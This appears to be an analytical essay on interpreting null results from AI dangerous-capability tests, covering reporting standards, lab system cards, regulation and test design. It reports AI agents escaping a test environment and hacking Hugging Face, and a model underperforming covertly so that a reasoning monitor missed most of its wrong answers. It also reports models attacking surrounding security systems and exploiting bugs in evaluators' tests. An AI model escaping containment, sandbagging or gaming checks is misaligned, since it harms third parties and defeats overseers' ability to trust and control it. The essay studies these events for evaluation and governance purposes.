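| Token budget | 50 million per attempt. The average attempt had completed 11 of 25 steps after 10 million tokens and 15 after 50 million | The model was still making progress when the attempts ended |
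| Tools | Command line and standard hacking software, without internet access | A real attacker would have more |
| Model version | Release candidate of 20 March, without safeguards. It refused in four attempts | Refusals explain very little of the result |
| Human comparison | Three of six professional testers broke into at least one network within 40 hours | The tasks are possible, and the model is not yet as good as these people |
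| Estimated accuracy | Sensitivity of 60–80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, mostly by judgement | A 10% prior falls to between 2.3% and 4.5% |
| Assumptions | A model that fails on these networks would fail on real ones. The model did not underperform on purpose | A reader who doubts either assumption should use a lower sensitivity |
| Period of validity | Six months, or until we change the model or its tools | The reader knows when to stop relying on the result |

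Thirty attempts on the same network tend to fail together, so the right upper bound on the success rate lies between 1% and 26%. If the correlation between attempts on the same network is 0.1, the 300 attempts are equivalent to about 77 independent ones and rule out success rates above 3.8%. A reader can do this calculation only because the entry gives the number of networks as well as the number of attempts.

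### A standard for reporting

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for question-based tests of chemical and biological ability. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and chose 28 criteria. Some go beyond the invented entry. For example, companies should say how long staff had to interpret the results before the release, and describe notable disagreements over what the results mean.

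For null results, the most important criterion is that a company should state which scores would count as strong evidence for or against a capability, and whether it chose them before the test. In the sample wording, a company registers in advance that a score below 60% on an easy multiple-choice test would rule out expert-level laboratory troubleshooting, because science undergraduates score 60%, and that a higher score would only call for more testing.

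STREAM grades only the reporting, so a company could earn full marks for an honest account of a bad test.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It compared the reports on 23 criteria. At least one report fully met eight of these, and at least one partly met another eight. No report met any of the remaining seven, which included a full description of elicitation and a statement of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion.

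Some of the details missing from reports change how the results look. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, the model beat experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version, so that comparison favors the model. On a virology test, OpenAI used an easier format with only one correct answer per question and reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. When SecureBio asked for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

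### Strong scores without an explanation

Stein-Perlman's 2025 critique of the same three companies made the more serious complaint that they published strong scores and then declared their models safe without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion.

OpenAI's placement of o3 below its biology threshold was one case, and Stein-Perlman found others in cybersecurity. OpenAI said that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges, but one of them, Deep Research, had solved 70% of the challenges, and OpenAI did not say how many would be sufficient. Anthropic supported its null result for Claude Sonnet 4 by repeatedly noting that the model was less capable than Opus 4. But Anthropic had been unable to rule out dangerous capabilities in Opus 4, so a weaker model could still be dangerous. Anthropic had also called one set of biology tests saturated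 and no longer valid for ruling out danger, but it used them again in its next report without mentioning this warning.

A commenter on the post replied that these tests involve no long tasks or continuous learning, so high scores may mean little in practice. That could be a good reason to discount a score, but a company that discounts a score for this reason should say so. Companies can also argue that they weigh all the evidence together and can't fix a passing score in advance. Reed and colleagues accept that this is sometimes justified, but suggest that a company publish an indicative set of results that would raise its estimate of the risk. The company could revise the set later.

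### What had improved by late 2026

OpenAI's September report on Astra addresses much of this complaint for biology. It gives a threshold for each test and explains where it came from. For three of the four tests of the model's ability to help novices, the threshold is roughly the 80th percentile of expert scores. For the fourth, a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge (know-how that people rarely write down), it is the score from choosing the experts' most common answer to each question.

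| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if every refusal counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Counting refusals as successes puts Astra above three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treats the model as High for that reason.

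Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests for the Critical level, so OpenAI reports a null result for that level. Readers can see how far below it was. Astra scored 0.528, about the same as its predecessor, at predicting which altered viral shells would package successfully, where the threshold was 0.600. It scored at most 0.45 at predicting which bat coronaviruses could enter which animals' cells, where the threshold was 0.75. OpenAI drew on a survey of 14 outside experts to set the thresholds. It says they were difficult to set, calls them preliminary and expects to change them as it learns more.

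OpenAI also published final results from two tests it was retiring. Astra scored 0.0% on one, a test of which proteins would bind to a target, while its predecessor had scored 7.6%. Astra is the stronger model overall, so the zero may reflect a problem with the test. OpenAI had found that a label in the test software revealed how many of the proteins would bind, and some early versions of the model had noticed it. Publishing only "below threshold" would have hidden both the odd score and the flaw.

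The null result on AI research is harder to use. One of the tests contained 41 bugs from OpenAI's experiments, each of which had taken researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%. OpenAI says this is below its indicative threshold for High, but does not give the threshold in its discussion of the result. If the score comes from one attempt at each bug, Astra fixed 32 of the 41, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 88%. This would be a clear null result if the threshold were 95%, but a near miss that chance could explain if it were 80%.

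In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and announced that it had reached High for AI self-improvement, while the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had not. Mowshowitz (2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*) credits the company for admitting this "rather than dodging". The September null result had lasted about eleven weeks, and a stated threshold might have warned readers that the next model would cross it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) makes another useful change by separating the tests that OpenAI used to assess each level from "additional informational assessments". In 2025, Stein-Perlman complained that readers could not tell which tests Anthropic's conclusions depended on.

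Progress at the other companies is mixed. Anthropic has named the CoBench score it would expect from a model able to replace its research staff, but it has not named the expert ratings that would put a model over CB-2. Google DeepMind publishes its full results in separate safety reports, such as the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), and puts a summary in the model card. A reader who opens only the card could miss the details, which is why McCaslin and colleagues want all the evidence in one document.

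### Testing before and after safeguards

Whether Astra's score on OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test is a null result depends on how the testers count refusals. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused or only partly answered another 16. If it knew the answers to at least 10 of those 16, its ability reaches the threshold. Counting all 16 as wrong gives a score of 63%, and counting them all as correct gives 90%. SecureBio, which tested Astra separately with its own questions, leaves refused questions out of its scores. Leaving out the 16 on OpenAI's test would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. A reader therefore needs to know which rule the testers used.

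Testing a version without safeguards avoids most of this uncertainty. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should report tests from both before and after they add safeguards. The earlier tests show what someone could do after stealing the weights or getting past the filters, while the later ones show what ordinary users can get from the product.

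Bowen and colleagues had no access to models without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough that the models would answer them. They then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 scored 70–75% on the questions and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45%, but both complied with fewer than 15% of the dangerous requests. A company that tested only the finished products would have reported the same null result for both. If the safeguards failed, o1 would be more dangerous than Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o scored about as well as o1 on the questions and complied with half of the dangerous requests.

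### A survey that could not support its conclusion

A detailed report can still fail to support its null result. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of its automated tests had saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines that survey closely.

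The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. The company in the earlier example adds safeguards whenever the probability of danger is above 5%, so even if every answer were "below 50%", it could not determine whether to add them.

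Five of the 16 participants first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been 15 answers below 50% and one missing.

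Anthropic's choice of whom to contact could also have biased the result. Questioning only the people who gave alarming answers can correct overestimates of the model but not underestimates. METR considered this a minor issue and had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five. METR was also concerned about the wording of the key table, which asked about capabilities that "we don't expect to see".

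METR doubts that people can judge how much AI affects their own work. Its *Progress Report* (2025) describes a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster. The trial suggests that the answers Anthropic's staff gave about Opus 4.6 could be far off, but it gives no reason to think they underrated the model, because the programmers overrated AI.

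Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because Anthropic had asked about full automation. AI could speed up research enormously without fully automating it, by doing all the engineering and running all the experiments while people still chose the direction.

METR says it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the original report alone. It agreed because of its own test results, and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating a risky field of science during months of public use. The null result was probably right, but readers in February could not have known that from the survey, and the evidence from public use did not yet exist. For future surveys, METR recommends more participants, neutral wording and an answer option such as "<1% chance".

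### Assumptions that only the developer can check

An outside tester can't always tell whether a developer has trained a model to do badly on certain tasks, or has withheld a tool that would make it much stronger. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it therefore gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" to answer. Each assurance rules out one way the results could be misleading. METR says the answers increased its confidence in the measured capabilities and in its monitoring of the model's reasoning.

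Such answers can be more informative than further tests. In the earlier example, a 20% chance of a shared fault left a 2.2% probability of danger after five null results. If the developer's answers reduced the chance of a shared fault to 5%, the probability of danger would fall to 0.6%. But the lower figure is justified only if the answers are true, and METR did not verify the ones it later received for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

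METR also had an AI system read GPT-5's reasoning for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose, and judged this unlikely. That check has since become weaker. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the model's deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it underperformed on purpose in its biology tests. But every null result for Astra depends on the assumption that it wasn't underperforming on purpose, and a usable report would state that assumption next to the result.

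*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to publish and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations. A developer might assume, for example, that it has considered every important route to harm, that a model must be able to do the test task before it can do the dangerous one, and that testers drew out the model's full ability. Outside experts would review the assumptions, and development would stop if the defence was inadequate.

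Barnett and Thiergart think developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions, especially for models that might act on their own. Their rule would therefore halt much AI development, which they may consider right but most governments would not accept. The first half of the proposal is far easier to follow, because a company can state an assumption it can't prove, and readers can then decide how much to discount the null result.

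### What the law requires companies to publish

Bengio and colleagues noted in February that most risk management by AI companies was still voluntary, but a few jurisdictions were beginning to write parts of it into law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarize the company's catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The company may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify what it removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

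Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice give the EU's AI Office a full report on each model, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that reasoning. They publish a summary, with a high-level description of the results and safeguards, only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

Neither text explicitly requires companies to publish the number of attempts, the token budget or the result that would have crossed the threshold. A company could probably comply with a short summary that would not let outsiders estimate the test's sensitivity.

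### Details that are too dangerous to publish

Some secrecy is reasonable. Someone might learn how to enhance a virus from a sample question about it, and an attacker who reads which six of ten steps a model completed knows which steps to give it. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that companies leave out such details, show them to an independent body such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body. In their sample question, they hide the pathogen, the genetic change and the protocol, but readers can still see the form of the question, the laboratory it assumes and how hard it is compared with the others.

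OpenAI did something similar when it found that Astra could break into a widely used browser. It reported that the first working attack, on a version that lacked some protections, took 29 hours, and that adapting it to the official release took another 12. It withheld the browser's name and the method because some systems might still be unpatched.

Elicitation is the hardest part to disclose, because the prompts and tools that show a test was thorough might also help an attacker. Reed and colleagues recommend that an independent body see the full details and confirm that the testers followed good practice.

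Most of the invented entry for Model X would give an attacker little or no help. A company can safely publish its threshold, the result that would have crossed it, the number of attempts and the version it tested. Security may explain why all three reports from spring 2025 lacked sample questions and full details of elicitation, but it is a much weaker excuse for omitting what would have changed the company's conclusion.

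### When the developer can block a review

Readers who can't see the evidence have to rely on reviewers who have seen it, and developers often control what those reviewers may publish. When METR reviewed Anthropic's survey, Anthropic had the right to remove sensitive information and to veto publication, but it did neither. METR wants future agreements to allow redaction but not a veto.

A veto does less damage if readers know that a review is under way. Anthropic let METR disclose the review publicly throughout, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. METR also published two versions of its review. One covers Anthropic's report as METR first received it, and the other allows for expected corrections, so readers can compare them to see which criticisms Anthropic's changes would resolve.

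Reviews would be far more misleading if companies could keep them secret. Suppose a company commissions five, each with an independent 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and publishes only the favourable ones. A dangerous model would have a 67% chance of getting at least one favourable review. If all five reviewers had announced their work at the start, readers could count the missing reviews.

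## What labs and governments did after null results

One objection to capability testing is that each null result makes developers and governments a little more relaxed, so a long run of them does harm even if every one was correct. If that is true, the effect should be visible in what developers and governments did. For example, a company might delay safeguards, cut back its tests, or discount a warning because earlier tests had found nothing.

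Complacency after a null result means relaxing precautions by more than the result justifies. The company in the earlier example was right to leave its safeguards off after a null result from the good test, but a null result from the weak test would not have justified that decision. Complacency is hard to prove from outside, because a company that discounts a warning may have been hurried or badly organised rather than reassured by its tests.

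The best record for checking the claim is from cybersecurity in 2026. Between July and December, there was a published null result, a real break-in, and two models that plainly had the ability in question.

### The July null result and the break-in

On 26 June OpenAI gave a small number of companies a preview of its three GPT-5.6 models as part of its work with the US government, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Previews GPT-5.6 Sol With Restricted Access and Stronger Cyber Safeguards* (2026). The system card followed on 9 July and placed all three models below Critical in cybersecurity. A model reaches Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

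OpenAI's main test for ruling out Critical covered only Sol, the strongest of the three models. Sol spent days looking for flaws in widely used, hardened software. It found credible flaws and in some cases gained partial control, but it never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI also ruled out Critical for the other two, Terra and Luna, because they had scored lower on other hacking tests.

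The results of an outside test were consistent with this. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol found and exploited serious, previously unknown flaws in several real systems but was clearly limited against hardened targets.

Agents in OpenAI's own cyber tests escaped the test environment on 8 July, a day before the system card came out, and reached the public internet without permission, according to a technical report OpenAI published later. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems while trying to solve their test tasks. OpenAI did not notice until an alert on 19 July led it to investigate. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the break-in two days later.

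The two models involved were Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, both with reduced safeguards. The research model did most of the damage. It was about the same size as Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. One Sol agent repeated an attack that another agent had already used and ran code on one of Hugging Face's machines, but its attempts to get further failed.

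METR (2026) investigated the attack on Hugging Face with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and the team spent six days at OpenAI's offices. About 700 OpenAI agents had taken part in the attack, and about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

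None of this proves that the null result for GPT-5.6 was wrong. Sol mostly followed another model's lead, and people can reasonably disagree about whether Hugging Face was a hardened target. But the null result was too narrow to show what OpenAI's models could do that month. It did not cover the internal model, whose abilities OpenAI was still measuring when that model got out. The main test also measured a different ability from the one used at Hugging Face. In the test, Sol had the source code of the software it was attacking and had to produce working exploits. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents attacked a live company without its source code and shared what they learned.

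### Astra and the UK's hardest network

Within a month of the null result, OpenAI had reached a different conclusion about its next flagship model, Astra. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical for Astra, which was still in development. By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra did reach the threshold. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into complete attacks.

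Astra was the first model that OpenAI designated as Critical, so the internal model behind the break-in had not received that label. OpenAI had shut that model down in July, and the label would have changed little inside the company. But knowing whether a model that broke into a real company had crossed the threshold would show outsiders how demanding the threshold is.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on the hard challenges rose from 17% for Sol to 39% for Astra, but that neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". An evaluator who had set the danger threshold at the Elite level would have reported a misleading null result for Astra, which its own developer considered Critical.

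The UK's AISI reported the next results on 1 December. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Twelve successes in a row rule out a success rate below 78%, by the same method that puts an upper limit on the success rate after a run of failures.

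These results don't show that a customer could use the public model to break into a real company. The models ran with their cyber safeguards off, and nobody was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also reports that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

Sol's failure on Zero Energy is a much better null result than most, because stronger models passed the same test. The Astra results do not contradict this finding about Sol, but they make it a poor guide to what attackers with access to newer models could do.

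| Date in 2026 | Finding | Models it covered | How it has held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | Below Critical | GPT-5.6 Sol by testing, Terra and Luna by inference | Nobody has shown it to be wrong, but it was too narrow to cover the model behind the break-in |
| 7 August | Critical not ruled out | Astra, in development | OpenAI confirmed Critical on 1 September |
| 1 December | Failed on Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Still true of Sol, but newer models have overtaken it |
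| 1 December | Solved Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI thinks it supports OpenAI's Critical rating |

AISI had not yet run Zero Energy on other companies' leading models, so the December report has no results for those models, null or otherwise.

### Warnings that did not stop the tests

The weeks before the break-in are the best evidence for complacency. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw agents in a training run leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a cyber test in which agents were misusing an internal system. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the system crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders took the system offline, revoked the agents' credentials and restricted what agents could do. Cyber testing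 resumed on 7 July, and the agents were on the internet again the next day.

OpenAI acknowledges in its report that, in hindsight, some of these early signals could have triggered a response sooner. In early July, the leaders responsible for incidents did not realise that the agents were coordinating.

METR and OpenAI also published warnings. METR released its summary of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the same day that agents in one of OpenAI's tests first took over the internal system. METR (2026) reported that Sol exploited bugs in METR's tests at an unusually high rate. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that GPT-5.6 went beyond users' requests more often than its predecessor did, though it described the rates as low.

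The evidence does not show that earlier null results caused the weak response. No published document shows OpenAI's staff reasoning that the agents were harmless because a test had found no dangerous capability. The responders seem to have treated each event as a security fault, which they fixed, and information about the agents' coordination did not reach the people who could have stopped the testing. The nearest link to null results is OpenAI's explanation that its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. That understanding presumably came partly from how earlier models had behaved in tests.

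Other developers made similar mistakes. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security tests over the summer. The same problem at four companies suggests that they all underestimated what models would do in a test, rather than that one team was careless. But most of the models got in by basic means, so the companies had probably overrated their test environments more than they had underrated their models' hacking skill.

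Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk, the risk that its models act on aims nobody intended, from "very low" to "low" after incidents. The change counts against the complacency claim because the company revised a reassuring assessment, though only after something had gone wrong. Neither rating comes with a probability, so readers can't tell how much Anthropic's estimate changed.

### Rare targets, near misses and Challenger

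Research on human judgement gives some reason to expect complacency even from careful people. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner ran an experiment in 2005 that resembled baggage screening, in which volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only one image in 100 did, they missed 30%.

Suppose the test in the earlier example relies on people to read its records, and its sensitivity was 0.8 when they missed 7% of the dangerous behaviour in those records. If they began to miss 30%, with no change to the written test procedure, the sensitivity would fall to about 0.6. The probability of danger after a null result would then be 4.4% instead of 2.3%, close to the 5% at which the company should add safeguards.

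The effect applies only to the parts of AI testing where people do the searching. Computers grade most tasks, and a program's accuracy does not fall after a long run of failures. Even among people, the effect varies. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that most of the extra misses disappeared when volunteers could correct a hasty answer, though people in later experiments still often missed some kinds of rare target. The effect also does not explain what happened at OpenAI in June, because the staff noticed the agents' activity but misjudged how serious it was.

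Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley's 2008 work on near misses fits those events better. They asked people to judge a space mission manager who made the same decisions in every version of the story. When luck kept a problem from ruining the mission, people rated the manager almost as highly as when no problem had occurred, and much more highly than when the mission failed. In a second task, people who knew that a spacecraft had survived earlier risks were more willing to take the same risk again.

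OpenAI's agents took over an internal system in late June, and nobody outside the company suffered harm. Testing restarted two days after responders discovered the full extent of the takeover. That looks like a near miss that people took too lightly, although OpenAI made repairs and did not treat the event as a success.

Some null results are near misses, such as Sol's partial control of hardened software. OpenAI's testers treated these partial successes as evidence that Sol was at the High level.

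The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower version of this process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights. Each time a shuttle came back safely, they and their managers accepted a little more damage as normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and argued that people had mostly followed the rules while the amount of risk allowed under those rules grew.

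The flights without seal damage were null results, and they became useful evidence once someone recorded the conditions of each. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers looked for a link between temperature and seal damage only among the flights with damage, and saw no clear pattern. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later included every flight. All four flights at 63°F or below had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

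The comparison with AI has limits. NASA kept flying essentially the same design, so each safe return was at least evidence about that design, whereas an AI developer replaces its model every few months. Seal damage was also a visible sign of trouble, which most null results in AI lack. The two cases are most alike when a developer keeps finding something that once alarmed it and adjusts its standard. Anthropic reworded its threshold for new weapons, and help that might have counted as dangerous before no longer did. This is the sort of change Vaughan warns about, but one revision doesn't establish a drift, and the company kept its expanded safeguards.

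People do not always read too much into a null result. The forecasters who learned the outcome of the 2025 laboratory trial lowered their estimates of outbreak risk only modestly.

### Safeguards and tests that came early

Companies introduced several safeguards before any positive finding, which suggests that null results don't generally make them relax. Anthropic applied precautionary protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and that June OpenAI announced stronger biology safeguards as its models approached the High threshold.

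OpenAI's response to Astra in August disrupted its own work more. It published its warning the day after it decided it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and more than three weeks before it concluded that Astra had. In the meantime, it paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and delayed parts of the model's development and release.

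The break-in makes this episode harder to interpret. OpenAI had already paused some of its training for two weeks because of what happened at Hugging Face, and it held back one large training run until 28 August. It had strong reason to be careful after causing a serious incident, so we can infer little from August 2026 about how it would have treated the same test results in a quiet year. The 2025 examples don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that a developer will act before it has proof.

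OpenAI also closed the gap that had let an untested internal model do so much damage. The system card for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it internally, and constant monitoring of what agents do and how they reason.

Some of the new evidence about behaviour is itself a null result. OpenAI put models in simulated tests where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Four weeks later, on 28 September, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software that other people rely on, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be true because they concern different situations, but Astra's zero in OpenAI's tests did not prove that it would stay within its limits in other settings.

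Government testing has not declined. AISI's list of publications has about 40 entries from February to late October 2026, compared with 33 for all of 2025, though this count doesn't measure how thorough the tests were. The entries include cyber evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Where testing has been cut back, the cutbacks may have other causes than null results. Outside testers are short of time before releases, and Anthropic tests less when its safeguards are already in place.

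AISI also had a suitable test ready when a new ability appeared. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Without that network, the institute might have learned about the ability from an attack. AISI then started building harder networks, which were ready for the Astra models, although its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, admitted that he had expected one of them, Zero Energy, to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

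De Zoete's surprise doesn't mean the institute was complacent. Its earlier null results had apparently led it to underestimate how fast models would improve, yet it had kept building difficult tests. An organisation can make a bad forecast and still be well prepared if it keeps testing whatever it expects to find.

### What governments do with a result

The British government uses AISI's findings mainly to warn people. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had reviewed the design of Zero Energy, responded to the December result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which told organisations to reassess their defences. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had already warned in June that AI could transform cyber operations within months. Martin reports that by late September nobody had seen a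 rise in attacks to match the record number of software fixes.

That absence of attacks is another null result, and governments have to decide how long to rely on it. That depends partly on how soon anyone can download a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September. AISI found in July that leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, an open-weight model could match Astra between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its measurement does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps in ability. Still, a government that planned its defences around the safeguards on today's closed models might have only a few months before attackers could avoid those safeguards by using an open-weight model.

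Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to a report in The Next Web that month. If a company reports a null result, the Commission can repeat the test with a larger token budget or better tools, which gives companies a reason to test more thoroughly themselves.

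The July break-in exposed a possible gap in these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, and therefore such testing. If they are right, the Commission can check a null result for a model on sale, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but has no authority over an internal model like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

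Members of the US Congress have put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. Transformer's December article *The strongest AI bills yet* compares them. Each would set up evaluations and a regulator in the Commerce Department, and would let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what a company would have to do before a release:

- The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The government's power to block a model would probably depend on evidence of danger, so a null result would usually leave the company free to release it.
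- The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. A null result would then become part of the company's case for permission.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

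Both a power to block and the stricter-sounding approval rule depend on the quality of the tests. If a test misses most dangerous models, a regulator that needs proof of danger to block a model will not find it, and one that needs reassurance to approve a model will be reassured too easily. Approval might even make matters worse, because a company that needs a null result to sell its product benefits from an insensitive test. The regulator would have to set the testing standard itself, or refuse approval when a test was too weak to have found anything.

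Evaluators inside the companies could see models that are never released to the public, which would close the gap exposed in July. Liability would give developers a financial reason to worry about harms that their tests had missed. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that continued, the length would grow about fourteenfold in 18 months, and null results from when Congress was debating the bill would be of little use to the new regulator.

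## Test designs that make a null result informative

A regulator that wants more informative null results has to ask for test designs that fix particular weaknesses, because repeating a faulty test adds almost nothing. Some designs make a test more sensitive or make it less likely that a single fault will undermine every test. Others shorten the delay before anyone notices a new ability, or produce the same evidence with fewer resources.

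### Positive controls

A chemist who finds no lead in a water sample can add a known amount of lead and test again. If the chemist still finds none, the method doesn't work, and the first result is no evidence that the water is free of lead. Scientists call this check a positive control. In AI testing, it means running the test on a person or system known to have the ability being tested.

Newer models provided the positive control for Zero Energy. AISI had planted no way into the network, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures could have meant that breaking in was impossible. GPT-6 Astra then broke in, which showed that it was possible. Astra's median success took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Constantin, whereas building the network took five months. However, a control must run under the same conditions as the test, and GPT-6.2 Astra had a head start. Its successes are a fair control for Sol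 only if Sol had the same access.

Human and machine controls detect different faults. If professional hackers can break into a network, the task is possible, but they can't reveal a fault in the agent software because they don't use it. Easier tasks, which the model should pass, can check the software but not whether the hard task is possible. The blog post *model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests an easy check of this second kind, in which the team that tests for dangerous capabilities also runs general benchmarks. Good scores would be evidence that the team's elicitation works.

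Some coding benchmarks have built-in controls. *Doc2Harness* (2026) tests whether models can write the software that surrounds a coding agent. In one case, that software should stop the agent from using a shortcut in its workspace to open a file outside it. The agent might fail to open the file because the software blocked it or because the shortcut is broken, so a control opens the same shortcut with another tool. If the control fails, every test that depends on the shortcut counts as failed.

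*V$^3$AST-Bench* (2026) gives each of its 212 risky tasks a harmless "capability twin". For example, one task tempts an agent to merge code although a required check is failing, and in its twin the check passes. The task counts towards the agent's safety score only if the agent completed the twin in all four runs. An agent that can't merge code therefore gets no credit for leaving it unmerged when the check fails. This design doubles the number of runs and discards some data. An agent that completes a twin 90% of the time will pass all four runs only 66% of the time, so about a third of such tasks would drop out.

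With enough controls, testers can measure sensitivity instead of guessing it. If the test in the earlier example catches at least 22 of 30 known dangerous cases, the company can conclude with 95% confidence that the test's sensitivity is above 0.55, the level at which a null result becomes useful. A test with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would have an 87% chance of passing this check.

Since nobody has 30 models known to be dangerous, testers have to plant some of the cases. OpenAI did this when it told GPT-6 Astra to underperform secretly. OpenAI's monitor missed most of the deliberately wrong answers, so readers learn very little when the monitor finds nothing. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends planting known errors for human checkers too, much as nuclear operators practise on simulated emergencies. Checkers might then also miss fewer errors, because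 people tend to miss rare targets and planting would make errors less rare.

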